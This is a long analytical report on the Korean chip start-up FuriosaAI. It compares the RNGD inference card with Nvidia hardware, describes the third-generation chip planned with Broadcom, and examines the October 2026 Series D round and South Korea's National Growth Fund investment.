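Nvidia's card outperforms a single RNGD card, but RNGD delivers more performance per kilowatt. It also delivers more per dollar if it costs less than about $12,300. That threshold would have been about $6,100 before Nvidia raised its card's price from roughly $8,000. The increase improved RNGD's value for money relative to Nvidia's card as much as doubling RNGD's speed would have, but Nvidia could reverse it.

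How a buyer should rank the chips depends on what limits them. Someone with one free server slot needs the highest performance per card. An operator with plenty of money but a fixed power supply needs the highest performance per kilowatt. Most others care about total cost, and electricity is a smaller part of that than FuriosaAI suggests in its marketing.

FuriosaAI's example of a company with 10,000 employees shows how small the electricity savings are. At peak, 2,000 employees use an AI assistant at 40 tokens per second. The company needs either 44 RNGD servers rated at 132 kilowatts in total or 49 Nvidia servers rated at 323 kilowatts. Even if every server ran at its limit all year, RNGD would save about 1.7 million kilowatt-hours, or $170,000 at 10 cents each. Over four years, the savings would equal about 11% of the $6.3 million list price of the 392 Nvidia cards. 이 reported in July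 that RNGD could nearly halve the cost of running an AI data centre. Lower electricity bills alone could not do that, so the purchase price would also have to fall, or the operator would have to avoid building extra capacity.

### Which Nvidia chip to compare with

The RTX Pro 6000 is a reasonable card to compare with RNGD, given the customers FuriosaAI is after. FuriosaAI says buyers who run models of about 32 billion parameters see this class of card as the best value. But most of Nvidia's data-centre business is in larger systems with HBM, and the evidence on how RNGD compares with those is older and more limited.

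In a slide deck, FuriosaAI (2024) compared RNGD with the H100 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. One Nvidia server with eight H100s produced 13,853 tokens per second. Seven RNGD servers, which FuriosaAI expected to fit in the same 15-kilowatt rack, produced 48,727, or 3.5 times as many. Each RNGD server was half as fast as the Nvidia one, and one H100 was about as fast as two RNGD cards. The server FuriosaAI eventually sold draws 3 kilowatts, so only five fit in the rack. That would reduce RNGD's advantage to 2.5 times per rack. The advantage would be about 1.7 times per kilowatt, because the H100 server uses only a little over 10 of the rack's 15 kilowatts.

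The same deck has the closest thing to an MLPerf result for RNGD. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, RNGD processed 11.5 queries per second at 185 watts, while Nvidia's L40S processed 12.3 at 320 watts. FuriosaAI measured both cards itself and marked the figures as unverified by MLPerf. The L40S has no HBM either. RNGD processed 1.6 times as many queries per second per watt, which is close to the white paper's figure. In both comparisons, the power gap used was smaller than the gap in rated power.

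Nvidia's newer systems far outperform the H100. Mujtaba (2026) reports in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* that the GB300 system performed 20 times as well as the H100's generation on AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark for AI agents. Koparkar (2026), writing for Nvidia in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports from the company's own measurements that the GB300's successor, Vera Rubin NVL72, delivers up to 30 times its throughput per megawatt on agents that write software. The two gains come from different tests, so they can't be multiplied together. Both are for agents with long contexts, where the new systems do best, and an ordinary chatbot would gain much less. But even a tenth of the GB300's gain would cancel RNGD's estimated lead over the H100.

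Results for these systems also depend heavily on the speed each user gets. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists a GB300 at 108,434 tokens per second per chip on a large Qwen model at one setting, but 22,121 at another, where each user gets 537 tokens per second. A chipmaker can make its rival look several times better or worse by choosing which setting to compare.

FuriosaAI's published comparisons do not include Nvidia's GB300 or Vera Rubin. An operator building a large new data centre for agents would need to see RNGD tested against those chips, and on present evidence RNGD would probably lose.

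### Existing racks, and the buyers they suit

Many companies cannot install Nvidia's largest systems, because a rack of 72 GPUs draws more than 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. When asked about raw speed, FuriosaAI says its 180-watt cards need only air cooling and fit customers' existing racks. According to TechRadar, the company says most data centres are limited to 8 kilowatts per rack or less. Peddie accepts this part of the argument even without independent speed tests, because a card that serves more users per kilowatt lets an operator delay construction.

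The RTX Pro 6000 server is also air-cooled, so against that rival the argument comes down to power. How much it helps depends on how many whole servers fit. The table uses the earlier April post's figures for 30 tokens per second per user:

| Rack limit | RNGD servers | Nvidia servers | Users on RNGD | Users on Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 kW | 2 | 0 | 190 | 0 |
| 8 kW | 2 | 1 | 190 | 94 |
| 15 kW | 5 | 2 | 474 | 187 |
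| 20 kW | 6 | 3 | 569 | 281 |

The 15-kilowatt case that FuriosaAI advertises favors its chips because five RNGD servers use all the available power, while two Nvidia servers leave 1.8 kilowatts unused. If a network switch needs half a kilowatt, only four RNGD servers fit and the advantage drops from 2.5 times to 2. Operators can also set a lower power limit on Nvidia's card, which may let them fit in another Nvidia server, though the card would run slower.

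RNGD makes most sense for a bank, hospital or ministry that must keep its data in its own air-cooled server room, has little spare power and runs a model of about 32 billion parameters for many people at once. It makes less sense for a company with spare power, unless the card is cheap, or for one whose model needs most of the RTX Pro 6000's 96 gigabytes of memory, because an RNGD card has half as much. LG has run a model with 236 billion parameters on four RNGD cards, but a model that size fits in their memory only if each weight takes up less than one byte.

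Korean buyers may soon have better evidence. K-Perf, a shared set of performance measures launched in December 2025, has a 15-member council that includes FuriosaAI, its competitor Rebellions, LG AI Research and several cloud companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *First Public Release of Domestic NPU Performance Indicator* (2025). Suppliers had each used their own tests, which made it hard for customers to compare chips, Asia Business Daily explained elsewhere. In a June 2026 pilot, FuriosaAI showed that its chips' performance scaled across several cards, while Rebellions ran a very large language model on a single chip, according to Edaily's *엔비디아 안 부럽다”... 베일 벗은 토종 AI 칩* (2026). However, K-Perf is meant for comparing Korean chips, and its council includes the companies whose products it measures.

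A government trial could provide more evidence. 한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] 공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로…범정부 인프라 다변화 속도* reported in September that South Korea plans to run civil servants' AI assistants on Korean NPUs and compare the chips' performance and cost with those of its existing GPUs. The government is not a neutral judge because it wants Korean chips to succeed, but it also has a reason to care about cost because it will have to pay for the servers and electricity.

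## May to September 2026: the third-generation chip with Broadcom

FuriosaAI is designing its next chip to compete with Nvidia's rack-sized systems. On 27 May 2026 it announced that it would develop this third-generation chip with Broadcom, an American company that makes network switches and helps customers such as Google build their own AI chips. In September FuriosaAI showed specifications for a chip with 12 HBM stacks, compared with two in RNGD. It hopes to start selling the chip, which Korean reports call Stork, in 2028.

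### What Broadcom does for its fee

FuriosaAI supplies the software and the Tensor Contraction Processor, the architecture it developed for RNGD. According to Converge Digest, Broadcom supplies the Ethernet links between chips, the circuits for PCIe (the standard connection between a card and its server), the packaging that joins several pieces of silicon, and the network switches. TSMC will manufacture the chip.

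FuriosaAI has divided the work in a similar way before. Its first chip, Warboy, and the Aries chip from Mobilint, another Korean start-up, have completely different AI circuits, but nearly everything around them is the same. Both companies built on a ready-made platform from SemiFive, a Korean chip-design service (전, 2026, *'HW' 짐 벗은 팹리스…미래 승부처는 'SW'*). This saved them time and money on parts that customers hardly notice.

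Broadcom sells a turnkey service, which can cover most of the work between an idea and a finished chip:

- front-end design, which works out the logic of the circuits
- back-end design, which arranges billions of transistors and wires to suit the foundry's process
- licences for ready-made blocks, such as the connection to memory
- orders for masks and wafers
- packaging, testing and mass production

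*백엔드에서 프론트엔드까지…DSP, 설계영역 확장* (전, 2026) compares the customer to a cook who hands over a recipe and lets another company buy the ingredients and run the kitchen. FuriosaAI designs its own compute circuits, so it probably buys less than the full service, but it and Broadcom have not published exactly how they divide the work.

A company that deals directly with a foundry pays for masks and wafers and needs its own engineers or contractors for everything else. A turnkey supplier charges for those engineers and its circuit blocks, and usually also takes a margin on each finished chip. If a chip cost $10,000 to make and FuriosaAI bought it at cost, FuriosaAI would need to charge $20,000 to keep half the selling price as gross margin. If Broadcom also kept half, FuriosaAI would pay $20,000 and charge $40,000. Nvidia, with a gross margin of nearly 75%, would charge about the same for a chip with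 that production cost. FuriosaAI could therefore afford Broadcom but would have little room to undercut Nvidia.

TrendForce's *Broadcom Partners With FuriosaAI on 2nm AI Chip Reportedly Made by TSMC* (2026) relays an industry estimate that the contract is "in the KRW 200 billion range", which in Korean usage normally means 200 to 300 billion won, or roughly $150 million to $220 million. For comparison, *세미파이브, 美 팹리스와 703억원 AI칩 계약 '역대 최대'* (박, 2026) reports that SemiFive signed a 70.3 billion won contract in September to develop an inference chip for an American start-up, covering everything from detailed design to packaging, testing, software and preparation for production. Broadcom's contract is worth about three to four times as much, but SemiFive's chip is probably much simpler. It uses LPDDR6 memory, which is cheaper and slower than HBM.

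Broadcom set its prices for companies like Google, and some customers left because of the cost, since they saw little technical difference between Broadcom and its competitors, according to industry sources cited by TrendForce. Broadcom then began looking for customers among chip start-ups, and Rebellions and DeepX were reportedly considering similar deals. FuriosaAI's Korean competitors may therefore end up with the same switches and packaging, which would leave FuriosaAI's architecture and software as its main advantages. More than two-thirds of FuriosaAI's staff are software engineers. 전 mentions another Korean chip company that delivered chips to a foreign customer but lost the contract at the final stage because its software tools were not good enough.

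### The September specifications

Youngjin Cho, the former Samsung executive who joined FuriosaAI in 2025, presented the chip at a Korean circuit design conference. The figures for the new chip come from *퓨리오사AI, 3세대 칩에 HBM 12개 탑재...HBM 물량 조달 어떻게?* (전, 2026).

| | RNGD | Third-generation chip | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | TSMC 5 nm | TSMC 2 nm | |
| Main dies | One of 653 mm² | Two of nearly 850 mm² each | 2.6 times the area |
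| HBM stacks | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Memory | 48 GB | 576 GB | 12 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.5 TB/s | 48 TB/s | 32 times |
| Peak arithmetic speed | 0.512 petaflops (8-bit) | 32 petaflops | Probably about 31 times at equal precision |
| Mass production or release | January 2026 | Planned for 2028 | |

A die is a single piece of silicon. Chipmaking equipment can print at most about 858 mm² in one exposure, so each main die is nearly as large as TSMC can make it, and FuriosaAI has to put two side by side to make a larger chip. Smaller dies handle communication outside the chip. Cho said the new chip is physically about eight times as big as RNGD, presumably counting the whole package with its memory.

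The memory figures depend on parts at the top of the range. When FuriosaAI published a picture of the chip in May, observers could count its 12 memory stacks but could not tell their capacity. In *Korean AI Startup, Furiosa AI, Is Doubling Its Chip Production*, Mujtaba (2026) assumed 36 gigabytes per stack, or 432 gigabytes in total. The September total requires 48 gigabytes per stack, which a manufacturer can reach by stacking 16 layers instead of 12 or by using denser layers.

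Each stack also has to deliver 4 terabytes per second, about two and a half times the speed of the newest type in Ma and Patterson's comparison. FuriosaAI says the chip will use "HBM4/4E", but the bandwidth target seems to require the faster HBM4E. At that newest type's speed, 12 stacks would give the chip just under 20 terabytes per second, or 13 times RNGD's bandwidth.

The full 48 terabytes per second would allow much faster generation in long conversations. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 128,000 tokens per conversation, an RNGD card has room for two users and can generate at most 71 tokens per second in total. The new chip would have room for 33 users and could generate at most about 2,750 tokens per second. AI agents often need this much context because they call a model many times in a row and keep adding to the text it has to process.

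The claim about arithmetic speed is less clear. 전 gives the increase over RNGD as 32 times, but 32 petaflops, or 32,000 trillion operations per second, is 62.5 times RNGD's 8-bit speed. A 32-fold increase would put RNGD at 1 petaflop, twice its 8-bit peak. Neither 전 nor FuriosaAI has stated the precision. The figures are most likely for 4-bit arithmetic, because chips can usually do twice as many operations when each number has half as many bits. RNGD cannot multiply 4-bit floating-point numbers, so its figure would have to be for 4-bit integers.

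If the new chip's 32 petaflops are a 4-bit figure, its 8-bit peak would be about 16 petaflops, or 31 times RNGD's. Alternatively, someone may have reused the bandwidth ratio, which is exactly 32, and the real gain at 8 bits may be 62.5 times. The lower figure is safer to use until FuriosaAI names the number format. For decode, bandwidth matters more than peak compute.

FuriosaAI promises industry-leading performance per watt, but the new chip's published specifications do not include power consumption. The RNGD chip draws 159 watts when running a language model. Doing 32 times the work at the same energy per operation would take about 5 kilowatts. The newer process and memory should reduce this a lot, but probably not enough for ordinary air cooling.

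The schedule is tight. TrendForce, citing Asia Business Daily, expects samples in the first half of 2028. RNGD took 20 months to go from its first chips in May 2024 to its first mass-produced units. At that pace, mass production of the new chip would start between September 2029 and February 2030. FuriosaAI may move faster this time, because a lack of money held RNGD back and Broadcom has far more experience with production. A release in 2028 could still mean a small number of chips for early customers.

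### Many chips working as one

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Two of the new chips could hold it and have 152 gigabytes left for users' conversations, but a large service needs more chips for speed. Such models usually have a mixture-of-experts design, which splits weights into groups called experts. With hundreds of users at once, their requests together use almost every expert, so the chips have to read nearly the whole model at each step. This would take two chips about 10 milliseconds, or 1.3 milliseconds if the weights were divided among 16 chips.

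The chips also have to exchange data. In each layer, the chip handling a token sends the token's numbers to the chips that store the experts selected for that token, then collects the results. A model with 60 such layers needs 120 exchanges per token. At 10 microseconds each, the exchanges take 1.2 milliseconds, about as long as the reading. At 50 microseconds each, they take 6 milliseconds, and most of the benefit of using 16 chips disappears. Any chip may need to exchange data with any other, which is why FuriosaAI (2026) gives priority to "an all-to-all-capable topology" in its announcement of the partnership.

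Nvidia connects its GPUs with its own technology, NVLink. In a GB300 rack, each of the 72 GPUs can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others through special switches, about 14 times as much as an RNGD card can send over PCIe. A GPU can also read and write another GPU's memory directly, so software can treat the rack almost as one large accelerator.

Broadcom wants to do the same with Ethernet, the standard most data centres already use to connect servers. Ordinary Ethernet sends data in packets that each computer has to unpack and process, which is too slow for exchanges in every layer. Broadcom's version, Scale-Up Ethernet, lets chips access each other's memory over the network, as *Targeting AI Workloads, Broadcom Reveals ‘World’s First 102.4 Tbps Switch’* explains. Data passes through only one switch, which keeps delays short. 이 reported in July that FuriosaAI planned to build Broadcom's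 Ethernet links into the chip itself to overcome the NVLink barrier.

FuriosaAI has not named the switch it will use, but The Register, cited by TrendForce, took the announcement to mean models like Broadcom's Tomahawk 6. This switch carries 102.4 terabits per second and can connect 512 accelerators, according to insideHPC's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6 102.4 Tbps Switch* (2025). Divided among 512 chips, that is 25 gigabytes per second each, less than half of what RNGD gets from PCIe. To match the GB300's 900 gigabytes per second, each of the 512 chips would need connections to 36 such switches. With 64 chips, five switches would be enough. Broadcom can therefore match NVLink's bandwidth in principle, but the switches and cables add to the rack's cost and power use.

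Broadcom also argues that NVLink locks customers in because Nvidia owns it, according to Futuriom's *Broadcom Chip Advances Ethernet for AI* (2025). Several manufacturers sell Ethernet equipment, so an operator could in theory replace the switches without replacing the accelerators. But Nvidia has weakened this argument by opening its links to other companies' chips through NVLink Fusion. It also offers those companies a special type of HBM with up to 30% more bandwidth per stack than standard HBM4E. A competitor that accepted Nvidia's terms could get both, but FuriosaAI has chosen to work with Broadcom instead.

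FuriosaAI's compiler could be a bigger problem than the cables. It schedules nearly all of RNGD's work before a model starts serving requests, but a mixture-of-experts model selects its experts while it runs. The compiler cannot predict which chip will receive the most tokens or how long a busy network will take to deliver them. FuriosaAI needs software that can adapt to these variations across dozens of chips, and customers cannot test that software until the hardware exists.

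### From company server rooms to the largest clouds

RNGD suits air-cooled server rooms, but FuriosaAI is aiming the new chip at hyperscale operators, the few companies that run the world's largest data centres. In *FuriosaAI scales inference beyond chips*, Peddie describes this as a move from stand-alone accelerators into complete infrastructure for inference.

One of these customers could order more chips than FuriosaAI has ever produced. They also have more alternatives, including designing their own accelerators, as Google has long done with Broadcom's help. FuriosaAI would have to persuade such a company that a start-up's chip is better than both the company's own design and whatever Nvidia sells in 2028. Its engineers would want to test whole racks, so FuriosaAI would have to provide cooling, power supplies, networking and people to repair them.

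ASUS may take on part of this work. In the September interview with 권, Paik said the two companies would expand from cards to servers, racks and whole data centres, and ASUS's Paul Ju promised more resources for systems and racks. Paik also described RNGD as a replacement for GPUs, not a supplement, and said the company estimates it is 1.3 to 2 times as cost-efficient as GPUs such as Nvidia's H200. That advantage might persuade a company to try a few servers, but a hyperscale operator would probably want a larger one before committing a data centre to a new supplier, especially since the H200 will be several generations old by 2028.

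### Twelve stacks per chip during a shortage

People in the industry doubted that FuriosaAI could get the memory for such a chip. One told 전 that HBM had practically vanished from the market, that even large companies struggled to buy it, and that it was unclear how a start-up would get any.

The quantities support this objection. Ten thousand new chips would need 120,000 memory stacks, three times as many as FuriosaAI needs for all 20,000 RNGD cards planned for 2026, and each stack would hold twice as much. Unlike RNGD, the new chip would also compete directly with Nvidia's newest accelerators for the latest memory. Even some prototypes of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra had less than half the 576 gigabytes that FuriosaAI wants per chip.

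FuriosaAI replied that if its architecture and software made the chip a commercial success, the supply problem would solve itself. This is partly true, because memory makers like customers with full order books. But FuriosaAI has to reserve the memory stacks long before it can sell any chips, and a hyperscale operator is unlikely to place a large order with a supplier that cannot say where its memory will come from.

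Broadcom is a more convincing answer. Industry sources told 전 that FuriosaAI had accepted the high cost of the turnkey service because Broadcom controls large supplies of HBM and of capacity on the most advanced production lines. Broadcom does have purchasing power. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that it had placed a huge order with Samsung for 2-nanometre chips, and Samsung is also one of the three large makers of HBM. A memory company therefore has good reason to respond to an order from Broadcom, even if it might ignore one from FuriosaAI.

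However, this explanation comes from outsiders. FuriosaAI's announcement mentions Broadcom's chip technology, links and switches, but not a guaranteed supply of memory. Broadcom also has much larger customers who want the same memory stacks. Unless the contract reserves a fixed quantity for FuriosaAI, Broadcom could supply Google first in a shortage.

### What the chip may cost

Broadcom's estimated fee is more than the 170 billion won that FuriosaAI raised in its 2025 bridge round, and at least 35 times FuriosaAI's 2025 revenue. The fee almost certainly excludes mass production and the salaries of FuriosaAI's engineers, but it is unclear whether it includes masks and test chips.

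The company was preparing a medium- to long-term research and development plan of at least a trillion won, about $750 million, according to 이. The plan included money from the National Growth Fund, a South Korean state fund for strategic industries, and a large part of the plan was for the new chip. 이 did not give an exact total or the number of years. Even a trillion won would exceed the roughly 820 billion won that FuriosaAI raised in October, only part of which is for this chip.

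Production would cost extra. If Broadcom charged $20,000 per finished chip, as in the invented example, the first 10,000 chips would cost $200 million.

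## October 2026: the round closes at $620 million

Bloomberg reported on 28 October 2026 that FuriosaAI had closed its Series D, and the company announced the terms in Seoul the next day. FuriosaAI raised $620 million, or 820 billion won, at a post-money valuation of about $2.9 billion. The state-run National Growth Fund put in $280 million. The fund and two state banks together supplied just over half of the money.

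### Who invested

| Investor | Million dollars | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| National Growth Fund | 280 | 45% |
| Existing shareholders | 125 | 20% |
| Foreign investors | 110 | 18% |
| UAMCO | 30 | 5% |
| Export-Import Bank of Korea | about 15 | 2% |
| Other new Korean investors | about 60 | 10% |

The first four amounts come from the company's press release, which Design & Reuse reprinted. Peddie pointed out that the three largest groups add up to $515 million, which leaves $105 million from unnamed investors. Of that, $30 million came as a commitment from UAMCO, an asset manager that Korean banks set up to buy bad loans. The Export-Import Bank put in another 20 billion won, according to 문 (2026), in *수은, 퓨리오사AI에 200억 직접투자...첫 벤처기업 지분투자*. FuriosaAI called UAMCO its largest new Korean investor after the state fund, so the remaining $60 million probably came from at least three smaller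 investors, of which the company named only Hanwha Asset Management.

The largest foreign investor was Infinitum, an American investment firm. 전 credits it with leading a large investment in Groq, the American inference start-up that made a licensing deal with Nvidia. But in announcing a $750 million round, Groq (2025) named Disruptive as the leader and listed Infinitum and Cisco among the returning investors. Cisco's venture arm also joined FuriosaAI's round. Because these two new shareholders had already put money into a specialised inference chip, their decision is better evidence than a general investor's. Groq's round valued it at $6.9 billion, more than twice FuriosaAI's new valuation.

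Singapore's QUDA Capital Partners has the closest personal link to Nvidia. Its founder, Charlie Foo, ran the Asia-Pacific enterprise business at Nvidia and at Mellanox, a networking company that Nvidia bought. He knows the customers FuriosaAI wants in the region, but he is also FuriosaAI's principal adviser, so his fund's investment is not an independent judgment of the company. The other foreign investors were Jericho Capital and Worldline Capital from the United States and NeoFort Holding from Abu Dhabi.

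All three seed investors, DSC Investment, KDB Capital and Naver, returned. DSC has taken part in every round. Naver, the Korean search company, invested this time through its Silicon Valley arm, NAVER Ventures. Yong Jung Park, a partner there, said the firm could help most with growth in North America.

Naver is also getting closer to Nvidia. In July 2026, it announced a partnership with Nvidia and the investment company Brookfield to build AI data centres in Korea. On 2 November, the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes ran both Chen's *FuriosaAI raises US$620 million, quadruples valuation to challenge Nvidia* (2026) and a story headlined "Nvidia to become Naver's third-largest shareholder". That is thin evidence that Nvidia is buying Naver shares, though the July partnership makes it plausible.

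Buying Naver shares would give Nvidia almost no financial interest in FuriosaAI. If Nvidia owned 5% of Naver and Naver owned 5% of FuriosaAI, Nvidia's indirect share would be 0.25%, worth about $7 million. The purchase could matter more for FuriosaAI's sales, because Naver would have less reason to buy RNGD chips if Nvidia were both its partner and a major shareholder. Naver runs large data centres and has backed FuriosaAI since 2017, but FuriosaAI has not named it as a buyer of RNGD.

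### What the new investors paid

The announced figures give the stake that the new money bought and the value of the company without it:

stake = 620 ÷ 2,900 = 21%

pre-money valuation = 2,900 − 620 = $2,280 million

Dina and others reported that FuriosaAI's valuation had quadrupled, from $735 million in July 2025. The ratio is correct, but the shares did not quadruple in price. The $2.9 billion includes $620 million that the new investors had just paid in. The value of the shares that existed before the round rose from $735 million to $2,280 million, or 3.1 times. Someone with 1% of the company in July 2025 owned shares worth $7.35 million then. After the Series D the same shares were 0.79% of the company and worth $22.8 million. (If FuriosaAI issued shares to employees in between, the rise per share was slightly smaller.)

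The price seems to have been settled well before October. In January, unnamed industry officials estimated the company's value at around 3 trillion won. In June, Financial News' *Government to Foster 'National AI Champions'* (2026) gave the same estimate for the pre-money valuation and an expected 3.8 trillion won after the round. The final figures match both numbers. FuriosaAI announced the Daum service and the Stockholm project between the June estimate and the closing, but the price apparently did not change.

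The round makes FuriosaAI's refusal of Meta's $800 million offer look good. Those who owned the company at the time now hold about 65% of it, worth about $1.9 billion at the new price. However, they cannot easily sell at that price yet, while Meta's offer would have let them sell in 2025.

The round also exceeded January's target of $300 million to $500 million, though much of the excess comes from a stronger won. Wowtale's *Rebellions Raises $424M in Pre-IPO Round as First Direct Investment* (2026) converted won at about 1,510 to the dollar in March, while FuriosaAI's October figures imply about 1,320. At the March rate, 820 billion won would have been $544 million, 9% above the top of the target range instead of 24%. The stronger won still helps FuriosaAI, which probably pays TSMC and Broadcom in dollars. 전 wrote that the company had far exceeded its original goal. That is fair for January's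 range, but by May the planned total was already around 800 billion won.

The Export-Import Bank bought redeemable convertible preferred shares, which investors in Korean start-ups commonly use. The holder can exchange them for ordinary shares, which is attractive if the company does well, or ask the company to buy them back on agreed terms. Korean law allows a company to buy them back only out of profits it could distribute, so this right offers little protection while FuriosaAI makes losses. If other investors in the round received the same kind of shares, the $2.9 billion valuation overstates what the ordinary shares are worth.

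### What the money has to cover

In October, FuriosaAI said it would spend the money on more RNGD production, its software and faster development of the third-generation chip. In January, Bloomberg's sources had listed overseas expansion instead of software. The company still did not say how much would go to each use.

This rough budget uses invented costs of $5,000 to make each RNGD card and $150,000 a year for each of about 200 employees. The Broadcom contract would cost $150 million to $220 million, if the industry estimate is right. The 40,000 cards planned for 2027 would cost another $200 million, much of it due before customers pay. That leaves $200 million to $270 million of the $620 million round for everything else, including $30 million a year in salaries, so the company could probably reach its first third-generation samples in 2028.

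Whether FuriosaAI could also pay to mass-produce that chip would depend on RNGD sales. If half of the 40,000 cards went unsold, $100 million would be tied up in inventory. FuriosaAI will need more money for its trillion-won research and development plan whether or not the cards sell.

### How much of it was public money

The state invested more than the $280 million in the headlines. The National Growth Fund invested 370 billion won, the Korea Development Bank 30 billion and the Export-Import Bank 20 billion, for a total of 420 billion of the round's 820 billion won, or 51%. The Korea Development Bank's money is easy to miss because FuriosaAI counted it among existing shareholders' contributions. The state's true share is somewhat higher because KDB Capital, a subsidiary of the bank, also invested an undisclosed amount.

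Private investors therefore supplied at most 400 billion won, or about $300 million, the bottom of January's target range. It is uncertain whether FuriosaAI could have raised even that much without the state. In April, before the fund had committed, Asia Business Daily's *300 Billion to Be Injected* reported that the company had confirmed 400 billion won of demand from private investors in Korea, and that the fund and the Korea Development Bank would add around 300 billion. The two state investors then increased their share to 400 billion, while the private share stayed the same.

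This suggests that most of the private money was available before the state's, and that the state made the round bigger without attracting much more private money. But the private investors already knew that the fund might invest, and some may have been interested only for that reason. About 145 billion won of the final 400 billion in private money came from abroad. If April's figure was accurate, Korean private investors paid about 255 billion, well below what they had indicated.

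The three state institutions' new shares amount to 11% of the company. The Korea Development Bank and the Industrial Bank of Korea (with its affiliates) had also bought about 5% in the 2025 bridge round, a stake the Series D diluted to 4%. If they kept those shares, state institutions own at least 15% of FuriosaAI.

### The National Growth Fund

In the Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025), the government justified the fund by citing an ageing population, foreign competition in high technology and a growth forecast near zero for that year. The commission, which regulates South Korea's financial industry, planned to spend 150 trillion won over five years on AI, chips, batteries, biotech and other strategic industries. Half would come from government-guaranteed bonds and half from private investors. 박 and 김 (2026), in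 *국민성장펀드 50조 늘려 200조… 우주항공 등 미래전략산업도 지원 [주요 부처 업무보고]*, reported that the government raised the total to 200 trillion won, roughly $150 billion, in July 2026.

Most of the money does not go into shares of single companies. The Financial Services Commission's *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy* (2025) divided the original 150 trillion as follows:

| Method | Trillion won |
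|---|---|
| Direct purchase of shares | 15 |
| Investment through other funds | 35 |
| Infrastructure | 50 |
| Low-interest loans | 50 |

FuriosaAI's 370 billion won came from the first category and used about 2.5% of it. An investment committee and a fund management committee decide on projects. A strategy committee of outside experts gives general advice but has no vote on individual companies. The Korea Development Bank, which houses the fund's secretariat, owned FuriosaAI shares before the Series D, so it stood to gain if the fund invested at a higher price.

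A company with few sales and no factory to pledge as security would normally struggle to get this kind of money. The Financial Services Commission admitted in *High-tech Industry Investment Worth KRW50 Trillion-plus Planned for Five Years* (2026) that the Korea Development Bank and the large financial groups tended to look more at a company's finances than its technology. It planned to have venture capital and private equity firms help find better candidates.

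For risky projects, the public part of an investment can also take losses first. Suppose the state puts 20 billion won into a project on these terms and private investors put in 80 billion. If the project loses 20 billion, the state bears the whole loss. Preferred shares, by contrast, usually give their holder a claim ahead of ordinary shareholders.

### Rebellions, Upstage and FuriosaAI

By June 2026 the fund had chosen three AI companies for direct investment. The amounts are those at approval, in billions of won:

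| Company | Approved | Fund | Korea Development Bank | Private investors | State share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellions (AI chips) | 26 March | 250 | 50 | 300 | 50% |
| Upstage (language models) | 30 April | 100 | 30 | 430 | 23% |
| FuriosaAI (AI chips) | 28 May | 370 | 30 | 400 | 50% |

The government began selecting chip companies through a project to create a "K-Nvidia". On 17 March, ministers discussed investment with five Korean chip designers: Rebellions, FuriosaAI, DeepX, Mobilint and Hyperaccel. Nine days later, according to Digital Today, the fund approved its first direct investment, a purchase of redeemable convertible preferred shares in Rebellions at a pre-money valuation of about 2.7 trillion won. Private investors eventually put in 340 billion won of the 640 billion that Rebellions raised, and the company was then worth about 3.4 trillion.

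Upstage, whose Solar model runs on RNGD to write Daum's search summaries, needed much less state help. Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Invests 560 Billion Won in 'Sovereign AI' Firm Upstage* lists 430 billion won of private capital from Mirae Asset and others. The chip companies' production costs may explain why the state funded a larger share of their rounds.

Lee Jae-myung visited FuriosaAI while running for president, and the industry minister visited in February 2026. The chairman of the Financial Services Commission, Lee Eog-weon, toured its offices on 12 May, according to the commission's *FSC Chairman visits Furiosa AI headquarters* (2026). The investment committee approved the funding 16 days later.

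The official reasons were general. A commission official told Asia Business Daily, for *National Growth Fund to Directly Invest 800 Billion Won in FuriosaAI*, that the company was competitive in chip design and could do well in the world market. Digital Today's *National Growth Fund bets 800 billion won on FuriosaAI* adds that the committee wanted to prevent a shortage of funds during mass production, because FuriosaAI did not yet have large sales. This is a sound description of the company's problem. It does not explain why the right amount was 370 billion won, or why the shares were worth three times as much as in 2025. (The "800 billion won" in both headlines was the expected size of the whole round, half of it private.)

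### The case for state investment

Korea is strong in memory chips but very weak in designing other kinds. Samil PwC's *K-팹리스일병구하기* (2025) puts Korea's share of world fabless sales at about 1%, against 70% for the United States. The accounting firm partly blames a shortage of money. Korean fabless start-ups had raised an average of $38 million each, compared with $83 million in the United States and more than $100 million in China, and 95% of the Korean start-ups had not got beyond early-stage funding. The firm calls for more public finance because Korean venture capital already depends heavily on it.

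FuriosaAI's history fits this account. It needed about 40 institutions to raise $125 million in 2025, and a single state fund then supplied more than twice that. Tae Yoon-seon, an analyst at KB Securities, told Financial News that the company still had modest revenue and was losing money, but that the fund's support could carry it through its financing difficulties. Rebellions made a similar argument in Asia Business Daily, calling the fund "patient capital" that lets a company make bolder and faster decisions about its supply chain.

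Dependence on Nvidia is the other main reason. 유 (2026), in *국민성장펀드가 찍은 AI 3총사···'서비스' 아닌 '인프라'에 베팅*, observed that all three companies supply infrastructure for AI services, either models or chips, and linked the choice to the wish to reduce that dependence. If Nvidia raised its prices or served other countries first, banks and ministries could turn to a Korean supplier.

FuriosaAI could make a noticeable difference here, at least for inference. The 40,000 cards planned for 2027 can together read as much data from memory per second as about 18,000 H100s. The national AI computing centre, which the fund is also financing, is to have 15,000 advanced AI chips. But Korea would replace one foreign dependence with several, because TSMC and ASUS make RNGD in Taiwan and Broadcom is helping to develop its successor. The government praised the Rebellions investment partly because that company has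 its chips made in Korea. It could not have praised an investment in FuriosaAI for the same reason, although the HBM on RNGD is Korean.

Samil PwC also recommends finding customers for Korean chips, which equity investment cannot do. It noted in 2025 that the government's own AI programme relied mainly on buying Nvidia GPUs, and proposed trying out Korean chips in the national computing centre. For FuriosaAI, an order for 5,000 cards might be more useful than new capital of the same value, because it would bring in money without diluting shareholders and give foreign buyers a large installation to look at.

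### The case against

Critics worried about prices before the fund had bought any shares. Asia Business Daily's *Concentration of Investment in a Few Companies May Inflate Valuations* reported recommendations to adjust the amount of money entering the market and to judge results over the long term. It also warned of moral hazard among venture capital firms, which may take less care over what they pay when much of the money is public. ION Analytics' *Korean VC investors expect national AI agenda to reshape their industry* reported similar expectations among Korean venture investors, saying that valuations "could balloon across stages", though not necessarily for every company.

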